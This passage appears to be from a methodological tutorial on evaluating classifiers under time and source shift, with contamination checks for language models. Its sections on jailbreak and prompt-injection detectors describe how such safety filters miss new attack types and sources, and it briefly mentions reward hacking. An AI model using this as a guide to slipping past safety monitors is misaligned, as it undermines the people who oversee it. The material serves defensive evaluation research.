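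Research papers became easier to predict around March 2024. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people had begun to write more like language models, at a time when ChatGPT was very widely used. If so, a model's score improved because the test data had become more similar to text written by language models.

### Benchmarks that select for large drops

WILDS and Wild-Time looked for data on which models got much worse, so averaging the drops in performance in either one would not show how much models usually decline over time.

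Koh and colleagues state that they only included datasets with a large drop in performance, and they describe several that they excluded, two of which were split by date. On Amazon reviews, a model trained on data from 2000 to 2013 was at most 1.1 percentage points less accurate on later years than a model trained on data from those later years. On Yelp reviews, the largest gap was three points, in 2018. Both comparisons tested the two models on the same reviews, so they are better evidence about the effect of time than many of the large drops that researchers quote.

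Yao and colleagues also required substantial drops, and the way they chose cut dates enlarged those drops. For each dataset, they tried every cut that put between 40% and 80% of the data in the earlier part and kept the one with the largest difference between earlier and later accuracy. This produces a positive difference even where time has no effect. If there were no real loss and five cut dates had independent random errors with a standard deviation of one point, the largest of the five measured losses would average about 1.2 points. Real cut dates share most of their data, so their errors are not independent and the exaggeration would usually be smaller.

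They left out a weather dataset on which accuracy was 46.1% after training on earlier months and 47.6% after training on all months. But they also wanted gradual change, so they excluded a drug dataset with one of the largest losses they found. On that dataset, the correlation between predicted and measured binding strength was 0.36 after training on earlier years and 0.72 after training on all years. Because the selection removed a very large loss as well as a small one, simply scaling the average down would not correct it.

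Roth's search of public datasets, which did not select for large drops, found an average time part of only 0.023 AUC. In Wild-Time, the AUC for predicting deaths in hospital fell by 0.18. The two studies use different data and reference scores, but the gap shows that results can depend heavily on which datasets a study includes.

Selecting datasets this way was reasonable for the benchmarks' purpose, because researchers who want to reduce the effects of distribution shift need data that shows those effects. The forum's engineers have a different question, which they will answer better with their own period-by-period table than with any benchmark average.

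Koh and colleagues rejected a date split of Amazon reviews because it showed too little change, but Holzinger and Colletti found that errors on later Amazon reviews rose by up to 0.13 from about 0.7. The later study gives rare one-star reviews the same weight as common five-star ones, covers newer years, and uses different test reviews when the training and test periods match than when they don't. Any of these could explain the difference.

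### A detector for attacks on chatbots

A small drop in performance can matter a great deal for a safety filter. A jailbreak is a message written to make a chatbot ignore its safety training. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) studied detectors that try to catch jailbreaks before they reach the chatbot. Their dataset has about 3,900 attacks and 19,650 harmless messages, dated from February to December 2023.

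Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, was fine-tuned on the first month of data and left unchanged. It missed 0.2% of attacks at first and 5.5% nine months later. The change in accuracy is modest, but the share of attacks that got through grew to about 27 times its initial level.

They then tried retraining the detector every week, using either human labels for the new messages or the detector's own predictions as labels. The table gives the share of attacks the detector caught at a fixed rate of false alarms.

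| Detector | First month labelled by people, 0.1% false alarms | First week labelled by people, 0.3% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 95.8% | 95.5% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.7% | 97.3% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 99.7% | 99.8% |

When the detector was well trained at the start, retraining it on its own labels worked as well as using human ones. Attacks changed slowly enough that last week's detector could label this week's messages almost perfectly. The self-labelled version did worse when it started with only a week of human labels. Retraining it monthly instead of weekly lowered its result to 95.6%, about the same as never retraining.

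Self-labelling depends on attacks changing slowly. When Piet and colleagues tested the detector on two kinds of automatically generated attack that weren't in the dataset, it caught only 10% and 14% of the successful ones. A separate system that judged messages by their effect on a chatbot caught 51% and 79%. A forum that relied on self-labelling alone could have excellent weekly figures and still miss a new type of abuse completely.

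### What the dates in the attack data mean

Most of these attacks do not have ordinary dates, because Piet and colleagues generated 3,000 of them from 76 templates on a website where users voted for the ones that worked. For each day, they drew ten templates at random, favouring those with many votes or fast-growing votes, and combined each draw with a different harmful request. A template entered the data on the day its votes peaked, although people must have been using it before then. They took the vote counts from 188 archived copies of the website and estimated them for the days in between.

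The result simulates what attackers might have used, based on real popularity, and gives a plausible order in which attacks spread. But a date in this dataset can be later than the attack's first appearance, which breaks the rule that a test item should first appear after the cut.

With 3,000 draws from 76 templates, each template appears about 40 times on average, so many test attacks are near-copies of training attacks with a new request attached. This repetition is realistic, because attackers share what works, but it means the miss rate rests on less evidence than the number of attacks suggests. At the average rate, a 28-day window has about 360 attacks, so a 5.5% miss rate is about 20 misses, and one or two popular templates could account for all of them. Weekly retraining may also work partly because of the repetition, since a detector that recognises a template once can learn from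 its later copies.

The harmless messages come from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations from the same months. Matching the dates of the two classes prevents the detector from using the month as a clue, but the detector can still learn how the two sources differ in style. Piet and colleagues also discarded more than a thousand role-playing prompts that other researchers had labelled as attacks, because they didn't fit the study's definition. A detector in real use would have to classify such borderline messages every day, so its false alarm rate would probably be higher than 0.1%.

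The date split covers only the fine-tuning data. Llama 3.2 came out in 2024, when the attacks had already been on public websites for months. If the base model had trained on them, the unchanged detector had an advantage on the later attacks, and a detector that a company could have built in March 2023 might have gotten worse faster. Measuring this would require repeating the test with a base model released before the first attack in the test set.

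## Interpreting a fall in scores after a language model's knowledge cut-off

Few developers publish a base model's training data, so people often look for signs of contamination in its scores. Suppose the forum's engineers are considering a base model with a knowledge cut-off of December 2024. Before fine-tuning it, they test whether it can identify which of the forum's ten rules each removed message broke. It identifies the right rule for 60% of the messages from 2024 but only 48% of those from 2025. The moderators post their decisions on a public page, and the engineers suspect that the model's training data included the decisions from 2024.

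Their inference runs as follows:

1. The messages from the two years are equally hard.
2. The model could have trained on the 2024 messages but not on the 2025 ones.
3. It does worse on the 2025 messages.
4. Therefore it trained on the 2024 messages.

The fall itself is a measurement, and with enough messages it is unlikely to be chance. Whether the model could have trained on the 2025 messages depends on its actual cut-off, which may be later than the stated one. (Semantic duplicates from before the cut-off can also help with later messages, which would make the fall smaller.)

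The assumption of equal difficulty is the weakest. It holds only if the messages from both years would be equally hard for this model had it trained on none of them. The 2025 messages might be harder for any model, perhaps because more of them broke two rules at once. They might also be harder for this model because its training data covers the news and slang of 2024 but not of 2025. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, call this second effect recency. It lowers the later score even if the model has trained on no messages from the forum.

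### LiveCodeBench

The best-known use of the inference is in *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024), which tested models that newer ones have long since replaced. Jain, Han and colleagues collected 511 problems from programming contests held between May 2023 and May 2024, almost all on LeetCode and AtCoder, and recorded each contest's date. They then measured how often a model's program passed all the tests for a problem.

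Several models did much worse on LeetCode problems published after a certain month. DeepSeek released its models in September 2023, and one of its base models scored about 60% on problems from May but about 0% on those from September. GPT-4o's score dropped on problems from November 2023 onwards, which matched its official cut-off. Codestral scored 36.5% on problems up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones.

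Two further observations strengthen the case. GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro, Mistral Large and the Claude 3 models showed no drastic change over the same months, which would be surprising if LeetCode's problems had suddenly become much harder. The falls also appeared mainly on LeetCode, while scores on AtCoder stayed fairly steady. That pattern fits training data that included LeetCode problems and is hard to explain by a general weakness on recent problems.

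The evidence is much stronger for DeepSeek than for Codestral. LeetCode supplied 235 problems over about 13 months, or roughly 18 a month, so a single month's score can easily be off by ten points by chance. DeepSeek's score fell from 60% to nearly zero, which is far more than chance would explain. Codestral's score fell by about eight points. If problems were added at an even rate, about 150 of the 511 date from February 2024 onwards, and the standard error of the difference is between four and five points.

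### Falls that contamination cannot explain

Zhang and Stadie applied the same check to questions the models could not have trained on. Their questions came from forecasting sites and asked for the probability of an event. For each of five models, they kept only questions settled at least 30 days after its documented cut-off, then divided these at the middle date. They scored each forecast by how far it improved on the site's own crowd forecast:

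$$s = (c - Y)^2 - (P - Y)^2$$

Here $c$ is the crowd's probability, $P$ is the model's, and $Y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Four of the five models scored higher on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. An auditor who mistook the middle date for the cut-off would have reported contamination in all four.

Zhang and Stadie attribute the gaps to recency, since a model's knowledge is more out of date for questions further from the model's cut-off. When they tested all five models on the same few months of 2026, the gaps shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017, so the size of the fall had depended mostly on the length of the period the questions covered.

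They also prove that scores alone can't settle the matter, however many items there are. Let $m$ be a model's error rate on items from before its cut-off, $m_0$ the rate it would have had without leakage, and $L$ the reduction due to leakage. Then

$$m = m_0 - L, \qquad 0 \le L \le 1 - m$$

The test measures only $m$. For the forum, $m$ is 0.40, so leakage could account for anything from none of the model's correct answers to all of them. The 2025 score narrows this range only if the engineers assume something about how $m_0$ changes between the two years.

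People still draw the inference without such an assumption. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) reports that forecasting models were more accurate on questions settled before their cut-offs, by 5 percentage points for GPT-5.4 Mini and up to 26 for Claude Sonnet, and attributes the difference to contamination. Contamination probably explains part of it, since the training data could well have included news reports of the outcomes, but the difference also includes the effects of recency and any difference in difficulty. Removing the exposed questions changed the models' ranking considerably (the rank correlation was 0.53). This is weaker evidence of contamination than it looks, because only 94 of the 208 questions remained, and using a smaller, different set would have changed the ranking somewhat anyway.

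### How the wording of the questions changes the result

In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026) examined whether the fall depends on how the test is built. They started from 20,277 mathematics and physics papers posted online between May 2023 and June 2025. They used OpenAI's o4-mini to turn theorems from these papers into multi-step problems, and filtering left 1,643 problems from 1,098 papers. They tested eight models, two from each of four families, with cut-offs between October 2023 and January 2025.

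The models scored slightly higher on problems from papers published after their cut-offs, by an average of 2.19 percentage points (95% interval 0.61 to 3.78). In physics, all eight models scored higher, by 3.6 points on average. In mathematics, the average gain was 0.8 points, and two models scored lower, Llama 3.3 70B by 5.2 points and o3-mini by 3.5.

The interval is probably too narrow because it treats the 16 combinations of model and subject as independent. All eight models answered the same problems, so a batch of easy ones in 2025 would raise many of the scores together. The rise also suggests that the later problems were easier, a possibility Zhang and colleagues raise when they suggest that more of the recent papers may be trivial. If so, the easier problems could have hidden a small fall due to contamination.

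They then made fill-in-the-blank questions from 400 of the papers by removing five terms from each abstract. Three of the eight models answered the questions, and another copy of o4-mini judged whether each answer matched the missing term. The table shows how many percentage points each model's accuracy changed after its cut-off.

| Model | Written problems, mathematics | Written problems, physics | Fill-in-the-blank |
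|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | +1.6 | +3.7 | −0.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +1.5 | +5.1 | −2.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | +4.1 | +2.5 | −1.5 |

All three scores fell, but the falls are small and none is clearly different from zero. With 2,000 blanks divided evenly between the two periods, the standard error of each fall would be about 2.2 points, and more if blanks from the same abstract tend to be right or wrong together. Llama 4 Scout's score rose by 0.5 points under one of the other two scoring methods, which measures overlap in wording. Three older models had larger falls, of 3.5 to 5.3 points, on abstracts from an earlier collection of mathematics papers.

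Even a reliable fall on these questions could have a cause other than contamination. The missing word in a 2025 abstract may be a term that had only just come into use. A model with an older cut-off would struggle to supply it whether or not it had trained on the earlier abstracts.

The researchers also had o4-mini rewrite 400 LiveCodeBench problems, changing the names, setting and test values but not the method of solution. For instance, a problem about finding two numbers in an array that add up to a target became one about finding two weights in a list. On the rewritten problems, the scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4 no longer showed a clear fall after their cut-offs. The researchers couldn't include DeepSeek's instruction-tuned model, whose scores had also fallen steeply on the original problems, because DeepSeek had withdrawn it.

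GPT-4o's fall in scores on later problems disappeared when the problems were rewritten, which partly supports the original interpretation of LiveCodeBench. If the later problems had lowered its scores because they needed harder methods, the rewritten versions should have shown the same fall. The result suggests instead that the model had benefited from familiar wording in the earlier problems. But this holds only if rewriting changed the difficulty of early and late problems by similar amounts, which the study did not measure.

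Rewording a test can greatly change its difficulty. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared original and reworded versions of four benchmarks. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a passage, even models without deliberate contamination scored about 21 points lower on the reworded version. They therefore subtracted a clean model's drop from the drop of each model they were checking. After this correction, models known to have trained on the test still dropped by an average of 18.7 points. The method missed models that had trained on the reworded version.

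The effect of rewriting varied by model in another *Test of Time* experiment, which used multiple-choice questions about dated events from Wikipedia. After rewriting, GPT-3.5 Turbo's fall shrank from 2.7 points to 0.6, and GPT-4's fall of 1.0 became a rise of 2.8. GPT-4o mini's fall shrank only from 7.6 to 5.0. A model can't know about events after its training data ends, so part of the fall should remain after any change of wording.

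### Tracing answers to their source papers

To find out why the two kinds of question behave differently, Zhang and colleagues used OLMo 2 7B, a model whose training data is public. They chose 40 papers from that data and made one fill-in-the-blank question and one written problem from each. They then computed influence functions, which estimate how much the probability of an answer would change if one training document counted slightly more:

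$$\text{influence}(z) \approx -\,\nabla_\theta \log p(\text{answer}\mid\text{question})^{\top}\,(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $L(z)$ for its loss on document $z$. $G$ approximates how sharply the loss curves around the current parameters, and $\lambda$ is a constant that keeps the calculation stable.

The researchers ranked documents from a sample of 10,000 that included the 40 papers. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions (31 papers) but only 17.5% of the written problems (7 papers). It was in the top three for all the fill-in-the-blank questions and a quarter of the written problems.

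This fits the idea that a model recalls an abstract more readily when the question repeats its wording. However, two texts with the same wording also push the parameters in similar directions, which raises the influence score whether or not the model could have answered without that paper. The reported results also don't include how often the answers were right. The 17.5% figure is still far above chance, which would put the source first once in 10,000 attempts, so the written problems kept some connection to their sources.

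### When scores do not fall

All 40 papers were in the training data, but their connection to the written problems was much harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn that evaluation data may be contaminated even if scores do not fall after the cut-off.

In *InteractBench*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for a sharp change in scores on 322 programming problems in which a program has to ask for information as it runs. For each year, they averaged each model's score over all problems from that year onwards. These averages changed gradually from one starting year to the next for all six models. Li and colleagues conclude only that no single date seems to drive the results.

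Their method averages scores over all problems from a starting year onwards, so it would have smoothed out any sudden drop. Suppose a model scores 60% on each of seven years of problems it has trained on and 48% on the eighth, which it hasn't, with equal numbers of problems in each year. As the starting year moves forward, the average falls from 58.5% to 58.3%, 58.0%, 57.6%, 57.0%, 56.0%, 54.0% and finally 48%. The 12-point drop becomes a slope that gets steeper towards the end, where the fewest problems remain. Plotting each year's score separately would show the drop directly, though a single year might contain too few problems for a precise figure.

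A small difference with a wide interval does not prove that the data are clean either. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1's predictions for periods before and after its reported cut-off. The success rate was 1.6 points higher for the earlier periods, with an interval from −5.3 to +8.5. The paper does not conclude that the benchmark is free of contamination, because the earlier and later periods also differed in the number of papers and possibly in difficulty.

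### Tests for whether a text was in the training data

The same confusion affects membership tests, which try to tell whether a model trained on a particular text. Many of them use the probability the model gives to the text, since models tend to predict their training data well. To check such a test, researchers need texts that were in the training data and some that weren't. When the training data is secret, they often choose them by date. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes several benchmarks of this kind. WikiMIA, for example, counts Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as "seen" and articles from after 2023 as "unseen".

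Texts from before and after the cut-off also differ in vocabulary and subject, so a test of whether a model was trained on a text can succeed by separating old text from new. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) points out that anyone who can tell whether a text dates from before or after 2023 can separate the two groups without using the model. According to *CheckMIABench* (2026), simple classifiers with no access to the model beat many published membership tests on the usual benchmarks.

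Tests for whether a model trained on a text can mistake a difference in date for evidence of training. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) shows this most directly. It compared Wikipedia text that a model's developers had held back from training with Wikipedia text from after 2023. The model had trained on neither, so a sound test should have found no difference, but the test separated them as if the older text had been in the training data. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) traces the effect partly to newer text sharing fewer short sequences with the training data. *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (2026) notes, in reviewing earlier experiments, that these tests do no better than chance when both groups of text come from the same distribution.

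Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, tried to limit the effect of a text's date when they tested whether OpenAI's models had trained on paywalled O'Reilly Media books. They showed a model one real paragraph and three paraphrases of it and asked which was the original. All four versions have the same subject and names, which removes much of that effect. GPT-4o picked the original more often for books from before its cut-off than for later ones, and its results separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.82.

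GPT-4o mini has the same cut-off and should face the same changes in language, but its AUC was only 0.56. Rosenblat and colleagues take this as evidence that changing language did not produce GPT-4o's result. The check is sensible but not conclusive, because a smaller model may be less sensitive to changes in language as well as less able to memorise. The sample was also small, with 24 books and an interval of 0.60 to 0.96 for GPT-4o's AUC, and two of the supposedly unseen books were contaminated.

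The engineers of a forum with a private section could run a membership test without comparing different years. They could use public and private messages from the same months, since a web crawler could have copied only the public ones. They would still have to choose messages on similar subjects.

### Comparing the falls of two models

The engineers can learn more from the fall in the score of their base model, model A, by comparing it with the fall in a second model's score on the same messages. The second model, model B, has a cut-off of January 2026, after both sets of messages. The scores are invented.

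| Model | Cut-off | 2024 messages | 2025 messages | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | December 2024 | 60% | 48% | 12 points |
| B | January 2026 | 66% | 61% | 5 points |

B could have trained on the messages from both years, so its cut-off doesn't explain why it did worse on those from 2025. Perhaps they are harder. If they are harder by the same amount for A, the engineers can subtract B's fall from A's:

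$$(60 - 48) - (66 - 61) = 12 - 5 = 7 \text{ points}$$

This difference of differences estimates how much A gained from training on the 2024 messages. B's higher scores don't matter in themselves, because a constant advantage cancels out. The estimate does require three assumptions:

- A trained on none of the 2025 messages.
- B gained equally from any training on the two years' messages. If more of the 2024 messages were in its training data, B's fall is too large and the 7 points are an underestimate.
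- Without training on any of the messages, both models would have fallen by the same number of points.

The last assumption is doubtful here. B's training data includes general text from 2025 and A's doesn't, so new slang lowers A's later score more than B's. Some of the 7 points may therefore come from B's newer training data. The engineers can reduce this problem by comparing only messages from the last weeks of 2024 with messages from the first weeks of 2025. Slang changes little over a few weeks, but the chance that a message was in A's training data drops at the cut-off. Crawlers take time to collect new pages, so the drop may be gradual, which would make the estimate too small.

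Another option is a comparison model whose cut-off comes before both years, so that it can't have trained on any of the messages. The comparison works only if this model loses as much from the passage of time as A does, and a much weaker model may not. Zhang and Stadie demonstrated this problem with a Qwen model on forecasting questions. The difference of differences was 0.020 with GPT-5 as the comparison and 0.055 with the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, although neither was clearly different from zero.

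Xiao and Cheng had a similar difficulty estimating contamination by comparing models from before and after a benchmark's release. For 9 of the 11 benchmarks, none of the models in a set of 12 was old enough to be clean. In a larger set of 69, the clean models were few and weak, and the estimated effect on GSM8K was positive or negative depending on how they averaged the questions.

The engineers can partly check the last assumption using messages from February 2026 onwards, which neither A nor B can have trained on. If the gap between the models keeps widening or narrowing in those messages, it may well have done so in 2024 and 2025 too.

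Zhang and Stadie used this approach to re-examine LiveCodeBench. They compared each model's scores on problems from within 160 days of its cut-off with the scores of models that had later cut-offs. GPT-4o's score fell 9.0 points more than the comparison models' scores at its cut-off, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell 9.5 points more at its own. Neither model showed a clear effect at any of the other dates tested. GPT-4o's result held up when they compared problems of similar difficulty, while Claude's became uncertain. These results are much better evidence of contamination than GPT-4o's fall alone.

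The same calculation gave −11.9 points for GPT-5. Zhang and Stadie conclude that an assumption had failed, because the comparison models had improved more than GPT-5 on the later problems. The failure was easy to notice because a negative result, taken literally, would mean that training on the earlier problems had made GPT-5 worse at them, whereas a mismatch in the other direction would have looked like contamination.

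Even when contamination is real, the difference between scores before and after the cut-off can exaggerate how much it helped. In a controlled experiment, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a model further on the same text, except that one copy's documents stated the outcomes of events in the test. The apparent effect at the dividing date was 0.052 for that copy and 0.012 for the other. But the stated outcomes improved the contaminated copy's scores on the affected questions by only 0.024 on average. Most of those outcomes were "no", so that copy also learned to lean towards "no", which made it worse on later questions.

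The forum's 7 points also need an error margin. With 500 messages from each year, and treating the four scores as independent, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.60\times0.40 + 0.48\times0.52 + 0.66\times0.34 + 0.61\times0.39}{500}} \approx 0.044$$

That gives a 95% interval from about −2 to 16 points, which includes zero. The true margin of error is probably smaller, because both models answered the same messages and the same ones tend to be hard for both. The engineers can account for this by repeatedly drawing random samples of the messages, keeping both models' answers to each message together, and recalculating the difference each time.

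## Testing for differences that the passage of time does not bring

Suppose the forum's filter catches 80% of the harmful messages from 2025, and the engineers have ruled out copies and contamination. The forum now wants to sell the filter to a cycling forum and advertise that it recognises new kinds of abuse. A good score on later messages is only limited evidence that the filter would work on another forum or on new kinds of abuse.

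For one thing, 2025 is only one of the years that could have followed 2024. If the election had gone differently, or another website had organised a raid, the messages would have been different and the score might have been too. Collecting more messages from 2025 gives a more precise measure of performance in 2025, but doesn't show how much performance varies between years. If the filter's true recall varies from period to period with standard deviation $\tau$, a test on $n$ harmful messages from each of $k$ independent periods estimates the average recall $p$ with a standard error of about

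$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{k} + \frac{p(1-p)}{kn}}$$

Suppose $p$ is 0.8 and $\tau$ is 0.04. Testing on 10,000 harmful messages from a single year gives a standard error of 0.040, nearly all of it from variation between years. Spreading the same 10,000 messages evenly over four years reduces it to 0.020, though the real improvement would be smaller because neighbouring years resemble each other. With only one later year, the engineers can't estimate $\tau$.

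The later data may also contain little that is new. Piet and colleagues' jailbreak detector still caught nearly all the later attacks in its dataset, but it missed most of the successful attacks of two kinds that were not in the dataset.

Several changes can also happen at once. In 2025 the forum's members argued about an election, the forum imported posts from a gardening site, and many students joined after a rival site closed. These are changes in topic, source and population. If recall falls by four points, the date split doesn't show which change was responsible. Recall may also hold steady because a gain on one group offsets a loss on another.

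The engineers can instead choose how the test data differs from the training data by keeping a whole type of message, a whole source or a set of units out of training. Holding out a random fifth of accounts, for instance, shows how well the filter works on people whose messages it wasn't trained on.

### Holding out a type

Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, tested a detector on types of prompt injection that were withheld from its training data. Prompt injection is text written to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's. Akhi generated 5,441 harmless and malicious prompts from templates and fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3, a language model often used for classification, to tell them apart. On a random split, the detector's accuracy was 100.0%. With three types of attack withheld from training, its accuracy was 75.5%, with a standard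 deviation of 3.3 points over three runs. Labeling every prompt malicious would score 66.0% on the same test.

The random split was an easy test because every type of attack in it was also in the training data, and 70.1% of its prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. The other test used only new documents and new wording, so the withheld attack types were not the only difference between the two tests. The breakdown below shows how much the other differences mattered. It comes from a repeat of the experiment in which accuracy was 75.3%.

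| Test prompts | Number | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Largest withheld type | 300 | 18.2% |
| Second withheld type | 180 | 88.1% |
| Third withheld type | 8 | 75.0% |
| Attacks of types in training | 323 | 100.0% |
| Harmless prompts | 418 | about 92% |

New wording alone caused no missed attacks, and the withheld types account for almost 90% of all errors. But most of those errors come from a single type. If the two largest types had swapped prompt counts, accuracy would have been about 82%. The 75.5% accuracy therefore depends on which types Akhi withheld and how many prompts of each the test contained.

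Akhi did not test a date split, and the dates of synthetic prompts would mean little anyway. The gap of almost 25 points shows how much a random split can hide, but it doesn't measure how much a date split would have missed.

Training on a few examples of the withheld types can close most of such a gap, but it can also make the detector block harmless prompts. Adding 24 attacks of the two largest withheld types to the training data raised accuracy on a subset of the test from 66.7% to 96.5%. When Akhi then tried harmless prompts in formats similar to those of the added attacks, the share that the detector correctly let through fell from 92.0% to 9.3% for one of the two types. The training data contained no harmless prompts in such formats, so the detector had learned to treat the format itself as a sign of an attack. A test of new types should therefore include harmless items that resemble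 them.

Withholding a type can also make little difference. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, withheld five types of jailbreak from training, one at a time. Their detector's AUC stayed between 0.99 and 1.00. It missed 0% to 8% of the withheld type, compared with 1.7% of jailbreaks on random splits. Three of the five types belong to one family, so close relatives of each remained in training. The detector caught every example of two of these three, and did worst on the type least like the others.

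The labels may have made this test even easier. Hawkins and colleagues used classifiers to assign types to the unlabelled jailbreaks, and report only that the classifiers were more than 80% accurate. Some examples of a withheld type may therefore have been mislabelled and stayed in training.

If the forum withheld threats of violence from training but included threats to publish people's addresses, it would be testing the filter on abuse fairly similar to what it had already seen. To advertise that the filter recognises new kinds of abuse, the forum should withhold each whole family of abuse in turn and test the filter on it.

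### Holding out a source

Data collections differ in format and style, and a model can learn these differences instead of the task. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) examined this with 105,000 prompts from 18 public collections, two of which were merged for testing. Eleven of the resulting 17 contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a model could label those prompts correctly just by recognising their collection. A simple classifier using a language model's internal activations identified a prompt's collection 89.1% of the time.

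Fomin trained detectors on the same kind of activations. The AUC was 0.996 when every collection contributed to both training and test data, and 0.912 when Fomin withheld each collection from training in turn. Across four language models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. Six of the collections had their own test portions, and withholding the rest of the collection from training lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 25.4 points.

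Part of the fall in AUC may come from how it was calculated. AUC can't be calculated for a collection with only one label, so Fomin pooled the scores from all 17 detectors and ranked them together. The best threshold varied widely between detectors, which suggests that their scores were not on quite the same scale. Pooling such scores can lower the AUC even if each detector ranks prompts well. The losses in accuracy on single collections don't come from pooling, but they do depend on the threshold.

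Fomin also compared withholding one collection with withholding a whole category. Accuracy on two collections of harmful requests was 71.1% when each was withheld alone and 44.6% when both were withheld, presumably because training on each had helped with the other. But withholding more data doesn't always make a test harder. Accuracy on a collection of email attacks rose by 9.9 points when related collections were withheld too.

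In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) first mixed prompts from nine sources at random. They then used a single fixed division of the sources, training on four and testing on the other five.

| Detector | F1, sources mixed | F1, five sources withheld | Attacks caught, five sources withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five classifiers based on word or character counts | 0.96–0.97 | 0.11–0.42 | 6–27% |
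| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.963 | 0.645 | 48% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.974 | 0.795 | 67% |

The F1 scores in the middle column are hard to interpret because 97% of that test set is malicious. A detector that labelled every prompt malicious would get an F1 of 0.985, higher than any detector in the table. The share of attacks caught is easier to interpret, but the test set has only 100 harmless prompts, so it provides little evidence about false alarms.

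Gemma scored 0.997 on the same five sources after training on the mixed data. Both splits divide the same collection of prompts, and the mixed split puts 70% of them in training, so Gemma had trained on most of the test prompts unless the researchers removed the overlap. An eighth detector, Mamba, scored 0.981, but its training data apparently included altered prompts from all nine sources. Neither score is good evidence of how well the detectors work on unfamiliar sources.

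The sources also differ in the type of prompt they contain. Fomin classes two of the five withheld sources as plain harmful requests, whereas the four training sources centre on jailbreaks. Some of the fall may therefore come from the change in prompt type.

Withholding a source doesn't guarantee independence either. Fomin found that 10.5% of prompts had exact copies in another collection, and all of these prompts were harmless. *RH-Detect* (2026) guards against such overlap in a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, where an AI system exploits flaws in how its work is scored. It withholds sources in six rotations and keeps identical prompts on one side of each split.

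The number of sources limits the precision of the result, much as the number of periods does, so $k$ in the formula above becomes the number of withheld sources. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) allows for this by resampling whole sources instead of single prompts when it computes confidence intervals. It also describes one of its evaluations as exploratory, because the researchers designed the split after seeing earlier results. Choosing which sources to withhold can leak information about the test, as choosing a threshold can.

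### When the unfamiliar set is easier

Researchers often label a test set "out-of-distribution" because of how they built it, and the label does not necessarily mean that the set is harder. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers screen either the messages going into a chatbot or the answers coming out. To test them on unfamiliar attacks, the developers assembled 5,681 jailbreak attempts using methods absent from the input classifiers' training data. The output classifiers scored higher on this set than on the ordinary one.

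The developers suggest two reasons. First, the set differed only from the input classifiers' training data. The output classifiers judged the chatbot's answers, which were not chosen to differ from the answers in training. Second, the unfamiliar attacks more often made the chatbot's answers worse, which probably made them look more suspicious.

Scores can also differ from one unfamiliar set to another. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) tested detectors on three sets from sources outside the training data. RoBERTa's macro-F1, which averages the F1 of the harmful and harmless classes, fell from 0.95 on familiar sources to 0.75 on the main unfamiliar set. A much simpler detector based on word counts had less consistent results. The table shows its AUC on familiar sources and two of the unfamiliar sets, with and without added flags for typical attack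 phrases.

| Test set | Word counts | Word counts and flags |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar sources | 0.896 | 0.920 |
| Main unfamiliar set | 0.673 | 0.739 |
| Set with suspicious-looking harmless prompts | 0.923 | 0.778 |

The researchers designed the last set to be difficult, yet the word counts alone did better on it than on familiar sources. The flags improved results on the first two sets but made them much worse on the last. Someone who tested on only one unfamiliar set could have concluded that the flags were a clear improvement or a mistake, depending on the set.

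Shire and Kim (2026) found something similar in *PIDS-Bench* with prompts about medicine, law, finance and programming. Two detectors trained by other organisations scored higher on these prompts than on the benchmark's "in-distribution" test. ProtectAI's F1 rose from 0.904 to 0.910, and Llama Guard's from 0.569 to 0.792. Neither had been trained on the benchmark's own data, so there was no reason to expect the "in-distribution" test to suit them better. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) explicitly limits its division into familiar and unfamiliar data to the models its researchers trained themselves.

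A small fall in the overall score can also hide a serious fault. Shire and Kim's own DeBERTa detector had an F1 of 0.988 on familiar data and 0.960 on the four specialised subjects, but it blocked about 31% of the harmless security-related prompts taken from public collections. Shire and Kim selected these prompts to provoke false alarms, so the figure doesn't predict the rate in ordinary use. It shows that a detector can perform well on one unfamiliar set and badly on another.

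### Crossing time with source

If the forum wants to sell its filter to the cycling forum, it needs to know how the filter performs on messages that come from both a new source and a later period. Suppose moderators have labelled messages from both forums and both years under the same rules. The engineers train the filter on some of the forum's own 2024 messages, hold back the rest, and test it on four sets. The AUCs are invented.

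| Source | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Own forum | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Cycling forum | 0.82 | 0.72 |

The top row is an ordinary date split, with a fall of 0.04. The left column keeps the year the same and changes the source, with a fall of 0.08. If the two effects simply added up, the filter would score 0.78 on the cycling forum's 2025 messages. It scores 0.72, and the extra loss is

$$(0.82 - 0.72) - (0.90 - 0.86) = 0.06$$

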